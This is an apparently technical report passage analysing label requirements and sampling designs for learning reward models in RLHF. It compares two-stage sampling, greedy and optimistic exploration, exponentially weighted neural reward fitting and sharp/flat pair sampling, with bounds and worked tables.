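In the two-stage bound, D²/β² + 1/(βε), the coverage term is added to 1/(βε). Under the local condition, the proof instead multiplies 1/(βε) by the coverage constant C, and the paper leaves open whether an additive bound is possible there too. The bound of C/(βε) still improves on the earlier analysis in *The Importance of Online Data*, which by the newer paper's calculation would need about C²/ε² labels. The next table compares the three bounds at β = 0.1, with D² and C both set to 10 and constants and logarithms left out.

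| Target loss ε | Sum | Product | Earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The sum is no smaller than the product when the target ε is loose, because the first stage alone needs 1,000 labels. It becomes much smaller once ε falls below β/D², which is 0.01 here.

These figures show how the requirements scale, but they can't serve as a labeling budget. The proof requires m to be at least 128 × (D²B²/β²) × log(2N/δ). With D² = 10, β = 0.1, B = 1, a thousand candidate functions and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 million labels in the first stage. For an unrestricted linear reward with d features, D² is at least d and log N grows roughly in proportion to d, so the first stage needs on the order of d²/β² labels. Scheid and colleagues' design similarly requires at least d² pairs.

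When the labels are comparisons, a factor of e^B replaces B² in both stages, because comparisons with nearly certain outcomes carry little information. Here B is measured in units of the label-noise scale.

### Evidence from small examples

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with five possible responses and a reward with 50 parameters. They compared sampling in two equal stages with drawing the same total number of labels from the reference policy, repeating each trial 10 times. Two-stage sampling gave a much lower loss, and the number of labels needed depended strongly on β.

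The reference policy in this test chose uniformly among the five responses. Direct calculation gives D² = 50 for this policy, the lowest value possible for an unrestricted linear reward with 50 parameters. A language model's outputs are far from uniform, so the experiment supports the method under nearly ideal coverage but provides little evidence of how it performs with a poor reference policy.

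Mixing the two sources also helps in the quadratic example above. If half the labels come from the reference and half from the β = 1/4 distribution, the variance of the reward error across the policy's outputs is 0.77σ²/n, compared with about 1.13σ²/n for the best single sampling temperature and 1.26σ²/n for the reference alone. The mixture therefore lowers the policy's expected loss by 39% compared with reference sampling, assuming the first fit locates the tilted distribution accurately.

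### Pessimism, and why the plain estimate can be enough

The two-stage method optimizes the fitted reward without adjusting it. This fails in the four-action problem that Zhu and colleagues constructed in 2023, whereas pessimism succeeds there under a coverage condition.

Pessimism requires the data to cover the best policy, but not every policy that a mistaken reward model might score highest. However, building a set of plausible reward functions and optimizing over it is usually computationally infeasible outside simple cases such as linear rewards.

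The four-action problem has no KL penalty, so if one label on a rarely sampled response is too high by chance, the policy can put all of its probability on that response. A KL penalty limits this damage because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this limit to show that the plain estimate also reaches the 1/ε rate on a fixed dataset without pessimism. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to (1/β) × e^(2/β) × coverage/ε, where coverage is the largest density ratio between pairs drawn from the reference policy and pairs in the dataset. The exponential factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. This guarantee is therefore too weak at low β to justify dropping pessimism, although the plain estimate may do better than the bound in practice.

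### Whether the learner must explore deliberately

Two-stage sampling relies on the reference policy to produce enough variety, and never selects responses for the uncertainty of their reward. Zhao and colleagues defend this by noting that best-of-N sampling from the reference policy competes with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, largely the same group (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) soon became more critical of the coverage assumption, calling it relatively strong and incompatible with practical uses of RLHF. Their alternative updates the policy after every label and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses that past labels leave uncertain, an approach known as optimism, or upper-confidence-bound (UCB) exploration. If the optimistic estimate is wrong, it is too high, so the policy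 tends to sample that response and the new label corrects the error.

They measure performance by regret, the total loss over T rounds. Their regret is of order (1/β) × d_E × log(NT), without a coverage condition. Earlier analyses of similar methods gave regret of order √T. The eluder dimension d_E is roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier inputs can still be wrong about a new one. For a linear reward, it is close to the number of features.

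Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, argue that the bonus is often unnecessary. Their greedy learner refits the reward each round and samples from the current tilted policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no tilted policy gives a response more than e^(2/β) times the probability that another tilted policy gives it. Every past label therefore carries some information about every future policy. The resulting regret is of order

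(1/β) × e^(2/β) × log T × log(NT/δ),

and it doesn't depend on the eluder dimension. The factor e^(2/β) takes its place. The table shows how large the eluder dimension must be before the greedy bound is better than the UCB bound over 5,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

| β | e^(2/β) | Break-even eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | about 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | about 4 billion |

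At β = 0.1, the greedy bound is larger than the worst possible regret until the learner has run for billions of rounds. If rewards lie in an interval of length B instead of 1, the exponent becomes 2B/β.

Some of this growth comes from loose proofs. Wang and colleagues also tightened the analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* of preferences that need not come from any reward function. In a bound that includes the eluder dimension, their change reduces the β-dependent factor from about 500 million to 15 at β = 0.5.

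But some exponential growth is real. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the learner has an accurate estimate of B's reward, and an unlucky label puts its estimate for A 0.5 below that for B. The learner then takes an average of 1 + e^(0.5/β) rounds to sample A again, which is 149 rounds at β = 0.1, about 22,000 at β = 0.05, and 72 billion at β = 0.02. If A is actually better, the policy loses reward throughout the wait. A UCB learner returns to A much sooner, because the bonus for A stays large until more labels arrive.

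A broad first sample also prevents this kind of delay. At β = 0.1, the two-stage bound contains a factor of 100 × D², while the corresponding factor in the greedy bound is 485 million. If coverage is reasonable, labeling reference outputs first is a simple substitute for an exploration bonus.

Experiments agree with the theory on the direction of the effect. Wang and colleagues ran greedy sampling and UCB for 5,000 rounds at values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at high and moderate β, while UCB did better once β was low enough. The problem had only three prompts, three responses to each and five candidate reward functions, so the crossover point can't be carried over to a language model. At β = 1, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* found slightly higher regret for greedy sampling than for optimism, though regret grew similarly over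 time under both.

In both papers, the name "greedy" is misleading for comparisons. The learner draws one response from the current policy and always draws the other from the reference policy, so half of the labeled responses come from a broad source whatever the value of β.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) suggests that the exponential growth comes from greedy sampling, not from the problem itself. With K possible responses and no prompts, a UCB method achieves regret of order (K/β) × log² T, up to smaller logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than order (K/β) × log T. When the penalty is very weak, the best possible regret is about √(KT), as in ordinary bandits. With deliberate exploration, regret therefore grows only in proportion to 1/β as the penalty weakens, and then levels off.

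### Rare responses and large reward differences

The greedy guarantees also depend on the choice of objective. At β = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies a response's probability by at most about 22,000. If the reference policy produces an excellent response once in a billion samples, the ideal policy produces it at most about 0.002% of the time, so a learner that never finds this response loses almost nothing on the KL-penalized objective.

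A developer who wants the best response has a harder problem. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure loss by reward, without the KL term. They argue that the policy's own randomness doesn't explore the possible responses enough, even with many samples.

They also object to drawing the second response from the reference policy. If it is much worse than the first, the first wins almost every time, and the label gives little information about how to improve the first. An error in the estimated preference probability causes a reward error about 1/σ′(gap) times as large, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The multiplier is 4 for equally good responses, about 150 for a reward gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. This problem hardly arises in the greedy papers because they assume rewards between 0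 and 1 with a noise scale of 1, so the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time.

To keep the number of comparisons from growing exponentially with the reward range, Chen and colleagues run their learner in several intervals. Within each interval, a fixed policy supplies the second response, and an exploration bonus favors policies that could plausibly beat it. The policy learned in one interval becomes the fixed policy for the next, so the two responses stay closer in quality. They prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially. They also report that the method outperformed baselines with and without exploration on all the benchmarks they used.

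Optimism alone does not ensure low regret when rewards vary widely. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) constructs problems where the regret of several existing optimistic methods grows exponentially in certain model parameters. These methods explore pairs whose outcomes are uncertain, but not the pairs most relevant to improving the policy. A different rule for choosing pairs makes the growth polynomial.

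## A neural reward model that must first find the relevant feature

Zhao and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a suitable class of candidate rewards, and Scheid and colleagues assume known features. A neural network has to learn its features from the same noisy labels it uses to fit the reward. Higuchi and colleagues analyze a simple case of this problem, in which the reward depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional input and the network must find that direction first.

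The input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and the true reward is

r(x) = g(u), where u = θ · x.

Here θ is an unknown unit vector, and g is a polynomial with an upper bound. Each label y is the true reward plus noise drawn uniformly between −τ and τ. The reward model is a network with N neurons. Neuron j applies a fixed nonlinear function to w_j · x + b_j. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a readout coefficient a_j and averages the results.

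Training has two stages, with temperatures β₁ and β₂. In the first, gradient descent turns the directions w_j towards θ, using one new labeled input per step, while the readout coefficients stay fixed. In the second, the directions stay fixed, and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) fits the readout. The first stage multiplies each squared error by exp(y/β₁), and the second by exp(y/β₂) or a similar weight computed from a proxy reward.

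Every input is still drawn from the reference distribution, and a lower temperature only gives more weight to those with high labels. An input can also get a large weight because the noise in its label happened to be positive.

### The information exponent and the generative exponent

How hard θ is to find depends on the shape of g, which Hermite polynomials describe. The first four are

H₁ = u, H₂ = u² − 1, H₃ = u³ − 3u, H₄ = u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

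When u is standard normal, any two different Hermite polynomials H_i(u) are uncorrelated. The i-th Hermite coefficient of g is the average of g(u) × H_i(u). The information exponent of g is the smallest i ≥ 1 for which this coefficient is nonzero.

A low information exponent i makes learning easier. The pull on a direction towards θ is proportional to the (i − 1)th power of its overlap with θ, and in 1,000 dimensions a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.03. The pull therefore starts at full strength when i = 1, at about 0.03 of full strength when i = 2, and at about 0.00003 of full strength when i = 4.

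The reward −(x − 2)²/2 from the example worked by hand has a first Hermite coefficient of 2, so its information exponent is 1. A network could find that direction from the plain correlation between labels and inputs. A harder example is

g(u) = −H₄(u) = 6u² − u⁴ − 3.

(The figures for this example are original calculations.) This reward peaks at 6 when u is about 1.73 or −1.73, and is −3 at u = 0 and −30 at u = 3. Its first three coefficients are zero, so its information exponent is 4. Labels do not correlate with u², even though inputs near the two peaks score better than inputs near zero. About 2% of inputs lie beyond ±2.33, where rewards are negative and quickly become extreme, and these few inputs cancel the correlation exactly.

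Transforming the labels can undo the cancellation. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any function of the reward can have. In the example, squaring the rewards gives a second Hermite coefficient of 192. No function of the reward has a nonzero first coefficient, because g is symmetric, so the generative exponent is 2. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) calls this the "general exponent" and cites a proof that it is at most 2 for any polynomial. It is 2 if the polynomial is symmetric around zero and 1 otherwise.

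### How exponential weights expose the direction

Exponential weighting also transforms the labels. At the start of training the network's own output is small, so the leading term in the gradient of a plain squared error depends on the label through the factor y. Weighting changes this factor to y × exp(y/β₁). Higuchi and colleagues analyze only this leading term.

In the example, the weights prevent the cancellation by shrinking the contribution of inputs with very low rewards. At β₁ = 10, an input with a reward of −30 gets a weight of 0.05, while an input at a peak gets 1.8. The weighted average of u² is then 1.22, while the weighted average of the squared input along any direction perpendicular to θ is 1. With enough labels, this difference is sufficient to identify the direction of θ.

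Higuchi and colleagues distinguish weak recovery, where a neuron's overlap with θ no longer shrinks like 1/√d, from strong recovery, where it reaches 1 − ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels needed are

weak recovery: β₁^(2(I − 1)) × d^max(p − 1, 1)

strong recovery: β₁^(2(I − 1)) × d/ε².

Here p is the generative exponent and I is the smallest power of g whose information exponent equals p. Since p is at most 2, both numbers grow only in proportion to d. In the example, I is 2, so weak recovery takes about β₁² × d labels. Without weights, the exponent is 4 and the same formula gives d³ labels. In 1,000 dimensions, that is a billion labels, compared with 1,000 × β₁² with weights.

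The theorem guarantees recovery of θ for only a constant fraction of the neurons, because each neuron's readout coefficient starts with a random sign, and the wrong sign pushes the neuron away from θ. The neurons' activation function must also have a nonzero Hermite coefficient of degree p, or the neurons cannot detect the signal.

The benefit depends on g's information exponent being higher than its generative exponent. For a reward such as the earlier quadratic, both are 1, so weighting doesn't improve how the number of labels needed grows with d. Even a small asymmetry that correlates the reward with u also lowers the information exponent to 1. But if that correlation is c, plain training needs on the order of d/c² labels, so weighting could still help when c is very small.

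### When the first temperature is too high or too low

As β₁ grows, the weights become nearly equal and the transformed label approaches y itself, so the cancellation returns. Higuchi and colleagues show that the signal shrinks in proportion to β₁^(−(I − 1)). At the other extreme, they argue that a very low temperature makes the network follow a few misleading inputs with high labels before it has found the right direction.

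The table below shows both effects in the example. The second column gives the number of labels needed to detect the signal without label noise, relative to the number needed at β₁ = 10. This number is proportional to the average square of the transformed label divided by the square of its second Hermite coefficient. The last two columns give the factor by which noise in the weights multiplies the number of labels needed, for uniform noise between −1 and 1 and for normal noise with the same variance. This factor is the average squared noise weight divided by the square of the average noise weight.

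| β₁ | Labels needed without noise | Multiplier, uniform noise | Multiplier, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 10 | 300 trillion |

Temperatures from 1 to 10 all work well here. This range is about 0.2 to 2 times the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 4.9. At higher temperatures, the requirement eventually grows with the square of β₁. The benefit over plain training still lasts until β₁ is about as large as d, because β₁² × d is below d³ until then.

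The harm from a low temperature depends mostly on the noise. If the noise is bounded, no input can be overrated by more than the bound, and the multiplier grows only in proportion to 1/β₁. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so at low temperatures the largest weights go to inputs with extreme noise, whatever their true reward. Higuchi and colleagues assume bounded noise, which is reasonable for ratings on a fixed scale. Under that assumption, the danger they describe is fairly mild in this example.

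The paper's formal condition is that β₁ exceeds a threshold that does not depend on d, but it gives no numerical value for the threshold. The condition is only sufficient. The proof expands the exponential for large β₁ and shows that the leading term dominates, but it does not cover lower temperatures. In the noiseless example, the signal stays positive at every temperature in the table, so a temperature below the threshold need not prevent recovery.

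### The earlier analysis with clipped exponentials

The idea that exponential weights lower the information exponent comes from work on transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that predict a new input's label from labeled examples in the prompt, without further training. The attention mechanism weights each example by an exponential, which in the paper's model includes a factor exp(y/ρ), where ρ is the attention temperature. The paper proves that a clipped version of this factor lowers the information exponent to the generative exponent.

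Their rewards can be any polynomial, so they use clipping. Without it, the exponential of a cubic would have an infinite average under normal inputs. According to Higuchi and colleagues, clipping meant that the temperature had to grow as a power of log d, a requirement they remove. They don't need clipping because they assume the reward has an upper bound, which excludes every polynomial of odd degree.

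The growing temperature seems a less serious limitation than Higuchi and colleagues suggest. They call it fundamental because it would make the weights nearly uniform and so cancel the benefit. But a signal that shrinks as a power of log d raises the number of labels by a power of log d, and the recovery times above already omit such factors. In 1,000 dimensions, (log d)² is about 48. In the table, even β₁ = 100 requires only about six times as many labels as β₁ = 10.

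In the earlier work, Nishikawa and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model, not a reward model, on the cubic H₃, whose information exponent is 3. They measured how many examples the prompt needed for the error to fall below a threshold, and this number grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16. The theoretical limit is d^1.5 for methods that use only plain correlations and d³ for kernel methods, which cannot learn new features. The slower growth suggests that an ordinary network can exploit the generative exponent, at least when it learns from examples in a prompt.

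Kuwataka and Suzuki cite other methods that reach the same rate as exponential weights by reusing labeled examples or changing the loss function. A developer who trains a reward model for several passes over the same labels may therefore already get some of the benefit of exponential weights.

### What the policy loses in the second stage

Once enough neurons point along θ, Higuchi and colleagues fit the readout coefficients with T new labels at a second temperature, β₂. They then tilt the reference distribution by the fitted reward, also at β₂, and compare the resulting policy with an ideal one, which tilts by the true reward at a chosen temperature β*. The value gap is the difference between the two policies' average true rewards. They split it into three parts:

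value gap = temperature mismatch + truncation + learning error.

The temperature mismatch is the difference in average reward between tilting by the true reward at β* and at β₂. Near a quadratic peak, a policy at a low temperature β has an average reward about β/2 below the maximum. Deploying at β₂ = 0.3 when the target is β* = 0.1 therefore lowers the average reward by about 0.1. If β₂ is below β*, the mismatch is negative, because the deployed policy has a higher average reward than the target policy. Flatter peaks give a smaller difference.

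A fitted polynomial may rise without limit far from the data, and its tilted distribution then may not exist. Higuchi and colleagues therefore truncate the policy, confining it to a ball in the directions that the network uses, and show that this loses at most a constant times β₂. They suggest that truncation may be unnecessary with other activation functions.

The restriction also rules out some of the worst failures, because a policy confined to a ball cannot follow a wrong extrapolation beyond its edge. In the quadratic example, the unweighted straight line sent the policy's mean to 8, although the reward peaked at 2. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that can search everywhere.

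For the learning error, they prove that

learning error ≤ (2/β₂) × M × coverage factor × fitting error.

M is the largest absolute true reward inside the ball. The fitting error is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward under the weighted distribution, ignoring any constant offset. The coverage factor resembles the one in Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound, but its baseline is the weighted distribution. It also averages the root-mean-square density ratio along the path between the two rewards instead of taking the largest ratio.

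Higuchi and colleagues' bound is proportional to the fitting error, while the one in Zhao and colleagues' analysis is proportional to the square of that error. The bounds differ because Higuchi and colleagues count only reward and leave out the KL penalty. The target policy doesn't maximize reward alone, so a small fitting error can change its average reward in proportion to the error.

### Weights from labels and weights from a proxy

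Weights computed from labels favor inputs with positive noise, so the fitted reward is too high. With noise between −1 and 1 and β₂ = 0.1, it is too high by 0.9 on average. If the noise has the same distribution for every input, this error adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't change the policy.

The overrating from label weighting would matter if some inputs were harder to judge than others. Suppose the noise lies between −1 and 1 for one group of responses and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. At β₂ = 0.1, label weighting overrates the first group by 0.9 and the second by 0.4. Tilting by this 0.5 difference multiplies the odds of the noisier group by e⁵, or about 148. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the noise is independent of the input.

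Weights from a proxy reward also avoid this problem, because they do not depend on the noise in the labels. Higuchi and colleagues freeze an earlier reward function and weight each input by exp(proxy/β₂), an approach they consider closer to practice. In the version they analyze, the proxy is the network with its initial readout coefficients, whose signs are random. They suggest updating the proxy after each block of labels and say that the same argument would apply within each block.

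For a reward with a quadratic peak, the brackets in their two bounds on the learning error are

label weights: β₂^(−1.75) × (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) × (Tδ)^(−1/4)

proxy weights: β₂^(−1 − k/2) × (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1 − k/4) × (Tδ)^(−1/4).

M and the coverage factor multiply each bracket. The first term in each bracket reflects how well the network can represent the reward, and the second reflects the limited number of labels. Here k is the dimension of the learned feature span, which contains θ and all the neurons' directions. The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

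The following scaling is an original calculation from these bounds. Halving β₂ multiplies β₂^(−1.375) by 2^1.375. Because the number of labels enters only as T^(−1/4), keeping the second term constant requires 2^(4 × 1.375) = 2^5.5, or about 45, times as many labels. With proxy weights, the factor is 2^(4 + k). Higuchi and colleagues note that k/2 can replace k if the proxy has an ordinary smooth peak inside the ball, which lowers the factor to 2^(4 + k/2).

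| Dimension of the feature span, k | Label weights | Proxy weights, smooth peak | Proxy weights, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 512 | 16,384 |
| 50 | 45 | 537 million | 18 million billion |

Label weights don't depend on k because the true reward varies in only one direction. Lowering β₂ narrows the weighted sample along that direction but not the others. A proxy can vary along every direction in the span, so proxy weights can concentrate on a region that is small in all of them. The span is also likely to be large, because the theorem guarantees recovery for only a fraction of the neurons. Each of the others can add its own direction, so k can be close to the smaller of d and N + 1.

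These figures are optimistic for a proxy because they hold the coverage factor fixed. If the proxy underrates a good region by 0.5 relative to everything else, the density ratio there can reach 148 at β₂ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β₂ = 0.05. More labels reduce the second term but cannot correct weights that come from a frozen proxy.

### Whether the second stage needs weights

The paper does not compare either scheme with an unweighted fit. Applying its lemmas to one gives a learning error proportional to

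β₂^(−1.25) × (1/N + ε + (Tδ)^(−1/4)),

again for a quadratic peak and with the coverage factor from the label-weighted case held fixed. Halving β₂ would then require 32 times as many labels, fewer than the 45 for label weights. The reference distribution covers the policy less well, which adds a factor of β₂^(−0.25), but the unweighted fit makes full use of every label.

This agrees with the quadratic example and with Ge and colleagues' result that weights mostly add variance when the model can represent the true reward. But both bounds are upper limits, so comparing them does not prove that an unweighted fit performs better. Weights could still help if the recovered features cannot represent the reward well, as happened with the straight line. The bound for label weights wouldn't show this benefit, because its proof multiplies the representation error by the largest possible weight.

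The argument for weighting is therefore stronger in the first stage, where it can reveal a direction that plain correlation misses. Higuchi and colleagues recommend a higher temperature in that stage and a lower one once the features are fixed, and compare this with gradually reducing a KL penalty during training. Zhao and colleagues' method follows the same order, but its second stage draws new inputs, so its success would not show that reweighting old inputs works as well.

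### Admissible deployment temperatures

The bounds suggest a way to choose β₂. A developer sets a tolerance for the learning error and considers only temperatures that keep the bound on that error within the tolerance. From these, the developer picks the temperature with the smallest combined bound on temperature mismatch and truncation.

If the coverage factor does not rise with temperature, the admissible set runs from some minimum up to the highest temperature that the theorem covers. When the target β* is below this minimum, the minimum is the best choice. For instance, if β* is 0.1 and the minimum is 0.2, the best choice is to deploy at 0.2 and accept a mismatch of about 0.05. Deploying at 0.1 would remove the mismatch, but the bound would no longer guarantee that the learning error stays within the tolerance.

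More labels, more neurons and more accurate features each enlarge the set, but slowly. When the labels are weighted and their number is the main limit, ten times as many labels lower the minimum by about a third. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.1 takes 2,048 times as many, so if 1,000 labels were enough at 0.4, the developer would need about 2 million at 0.1.

A developer could not compute this set for a real reward model. The bounds leave out constants that depend on the reward, the radius of the ball and the learned directions, and some of these constants may grow with N. The coverage factor depends on the fitted reward, so Higuchi and colleagues replace it with an upper limit that they assume is known. This leaves a qualitative rule that a reward model fitted to few labels should control a policy only at a fairly high temperature.

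### Limits of the single-direction model

The paper and its seven appendices contain proofs but no simulations. The model would be easy to simulate, since that needs only normally distributed inputs, a polynomial and a small network. A simulation could show whether recovery fails below the threshold on β₁ and whether proxy weights perform as badly as their bound allows, since the paper gives no evidence on either point.

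The error may also fall faster with T than the bound implies. The proof gives a squared fitting error that falls only as 1/√T, so at a fixed temperature, halving the second term of the bound takes 16 times as many labels. In the quadratic example, where the features were known, the squared error fell as 1/n. If a sharper proof achieved that rate here, with the same dependence on β₂, lowering the temperature would require far fewer extra labels.

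The assumption of normal inputs is harder to relax because both exponents are defined using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated only for normal inputs. Language-model responses are sequences of tokens, and their quality probably depends on more than one feature. Higuchi and colleagues list both other input distributions and rewards with several hidden directions as future work.

The theory also assumes that labels are numerical scores rather than comparisons. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, and any function of a two-valued label is a rescaled and shifted version of that label. Transforming the label, exponentially or otherwise, therefore can't expose a signal that plain correlation misses.

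The transformation may be unnecessary with comparisons, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response wins levels off near zero for very low rewards. In the example with two peaks, an input at u = 3 would lose almost every comparison, but a loss counts the same however bad the input is, so the rare terrible inputs no longer cancel the correlation with u². A network could therefore find the direction from unweighted comparisons.

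## Comparing responses from a sharper and a flatter version of the policy

A comparison between a very good response and a much worse one provides little information, because its outcome is nearly certain. A developer can compensate by changing which responses are compared, for example by pairing a response from a sharper version of the current policy, which favors high-reward responses more strongly, with one from a flatter version, which favors them less.

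### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The information that one comparison gives about the weights is

p(1 − p) × b bᵀ,

where p is the probability that response A beats response B and b is the difference between their features. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 for a tie and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain.

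The noisiest labels, those near a tie, have the largest factor because the win probability also responds most strongly to a change in reward there. The slope of the win probability and the variance of the label are both p(1 − p), so the information, which is the squared slope divided by the variance, is also p(1 − p).

Near-ties still provide little information if the two responses hardly differ, because b is then small. With a single feature, the reward gap Δ is proportional to b, so the information is proportional to Δ² × p(1 − p). The table shows values of this quantity calculated for this report, with gaps measured in units of the label-noise scale.

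| Reward gap Δ | Win rate of the better response | Δ² × p(1 − p) | Labels needed, relative to the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 97 |

The best reward gap between the two responses is about 2.4, where labelers prefer the better response 92% of the time. A developer who compared only responses with nearly equal rewards would therefore need several times as many labels.

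With more than one feature, a tie can be highly informative. One clinical note might be complete but badly organized, and another well organized but missing a detail. If labelers split evenly between them, p(1 − p) is at its maximum and b is also large, so the comparison shows how labelers weigh completeness against organization. Shen and colleagues similarly conclude from the formula that feature differences should be diverse and outcomes should not be close to certain.

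According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), early RLHF developers used a heuristic: they trained several reward models and asked for labels on the pairs where the models' predictions differed most. This made performance worse on some tasks. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents D-optimal design as a better-founded alternative. Both approaches select from existing pairs, but a developer can also change how the policy generates pairs.

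### Why ordinary pairs point the policy in the wrong direction

Practitioners commonly draw both responses from the current policy. Feng and colleagues show that training on these pairs does not move the policy in the direction that raises the KL-penalized objective fastest.

Take a pair with a true reward gap and a fitted reward gap, and call the difference between them the error. The gradient of the objective averages this error, multiplied by the difference between the two responses' reward gradients, over pairs from the current policy. DPO's gradient has the same form, except that it replaces the error with

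σ(true gap) − σ(fitted gap),

which for small errors is about σ′(gap) times the error. The slope σ′ is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. DPO therefore gives an error on a tied pair about 14 times as much weight as an equal error on a pair with a gap of 4, although both matter equally to the objective.

The remedy is to draw wide-gap pairs more often, in proportion to 1/σ′. This would be awkward if it required scoring every possible pair, but the reciprocal slope has a convenient form:

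1/σ′(Δ) = (1 + e^Δ)(1 + e^(−Δ)) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

Because Δ = r(A) − r(B), the term e^Δ equals e^(r(A)) × e^(−r(B)). A developer can sample pairs with this weight by drawing A from the policy reweighted by e^r (the sharper version) and, independently, B from the policy reweighted by e^(−r) (the flatter version). The term e^(−Δ) corresponds to the same procedure with A and B swapped, and the constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs. Mixing ordinary and sharp-flat pairs in the right ratio gives exactly the density needed.

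The true reward is unknown, so the developer uses DPO's implied reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the current policy to the reference. The correction is only as accurate as this implied reward.

The three responses in the first example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the current policy is the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, it produces C 66% of the time. The sharper version produces C 86% of the time, and the flatter version 34%. Under the exact ratio, 60% of the pairs are sharp-flat and 40% are ordinary.

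| Pair | Reward gap | Share with ordinary pairs only | Share with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| A and B | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| B and C | 1 | 35% | 36% |
| The same response twice | 0 | 51% | 41% |

The widest comparison becomes almost twice as common. Fewer labels also go to identical responses, which reveal nothing.

### The two versions as tilt temperatures

Feng and colleagues' method, PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback), uses these sharper and flatter policies. Both are tilts of the reference distribution. The current policy is the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the implied reward, so multiplying by e^r or e^(−r) gives

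sharper: reference × exp((1/β + 1) r)

flatter: reference × exp((1/β − 1) r),

each rescaled to sum to one. Their tilt temperatures are β/(1 + β) and β/(1 − β).

At β = 0.5, these temperatures are 0.33 and 1. At β = 0.1, they are 0.091 and 0.111, so both versions stay close to the current policy. At β = 1, the flatter version is the reference itself, and above 1 it favors responses with low rewards. The method adds no setting for the developer to tune, but it behaves quite differently at different strengths of the KL penalty.

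A small difference in temperature can still matter when rewards vary widely. For two responses whose implied rewards differ by 1, the sharper version's odds of producing the better one are e² (about 7.4) times the flatter version's, for any β. If the policy's responses nearly all have the same implied reward, sharp-flat pairs are almost the same as ordinary pairs.

Two-stage sampling also combines broad and concentrated sources, but in separate rounds, whereas here the contrast is within each pair.

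### How quickly training converges

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze the same mixture in a simpler setting. The policy has a separate parameter for each of K possible responses, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary pairs come from a uniform distribution over the responses. In each sharp-flat pair, one response comes from that distribution tilted toward higher reward, and the other from the same distribution tilted toward lower reward.

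They measure the largest error in the reward difference between any two responses after T steps of gradient descent. Training starts from the reference policy with a step size of 1/(β²K). If the gradients are exact, the error is at most

uniform pairs: 0.588^T

mixture based on the true reward: 0.5^(2^T − 1)

mixture based on the implied reward: 0.611^(2^T − 1).

Only the implied-reward mixture is a practical alternative to uniform pairs.

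| Steps | Bound for uniform pairs | Bound for the implied-reward mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

The error bound for uniform sampling takes 29 steps to reach the value that the mixture's bound reaches at step 5. These are only upper limits on the error, but Shi and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast uniform sampling can converge. With three responses whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, its error near the solution shrinks by at most a roughly constant factor per step, at any step size up to twice the one above.

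Under uniform sampling, the slope makes errors on wide-gap pairs affect the gradient less than errors on narrow-gap pairs, so no single step size corrects both. The mixture gives all errors the same weight to first order, so one step of the right size removes the first-order error and leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous one.

Exact gradients amount to unlimited labels, so this result concerns the number of training steps, not the number of labels. Shi and colleagues also analyze gradients with random noise. If the noise scale ν is below 1/576, about log₂(1/ν) steps reduce the root-mean-square error to at most 14ν. With ν = 0.001, that is nine steps and an error of at most 0.014.

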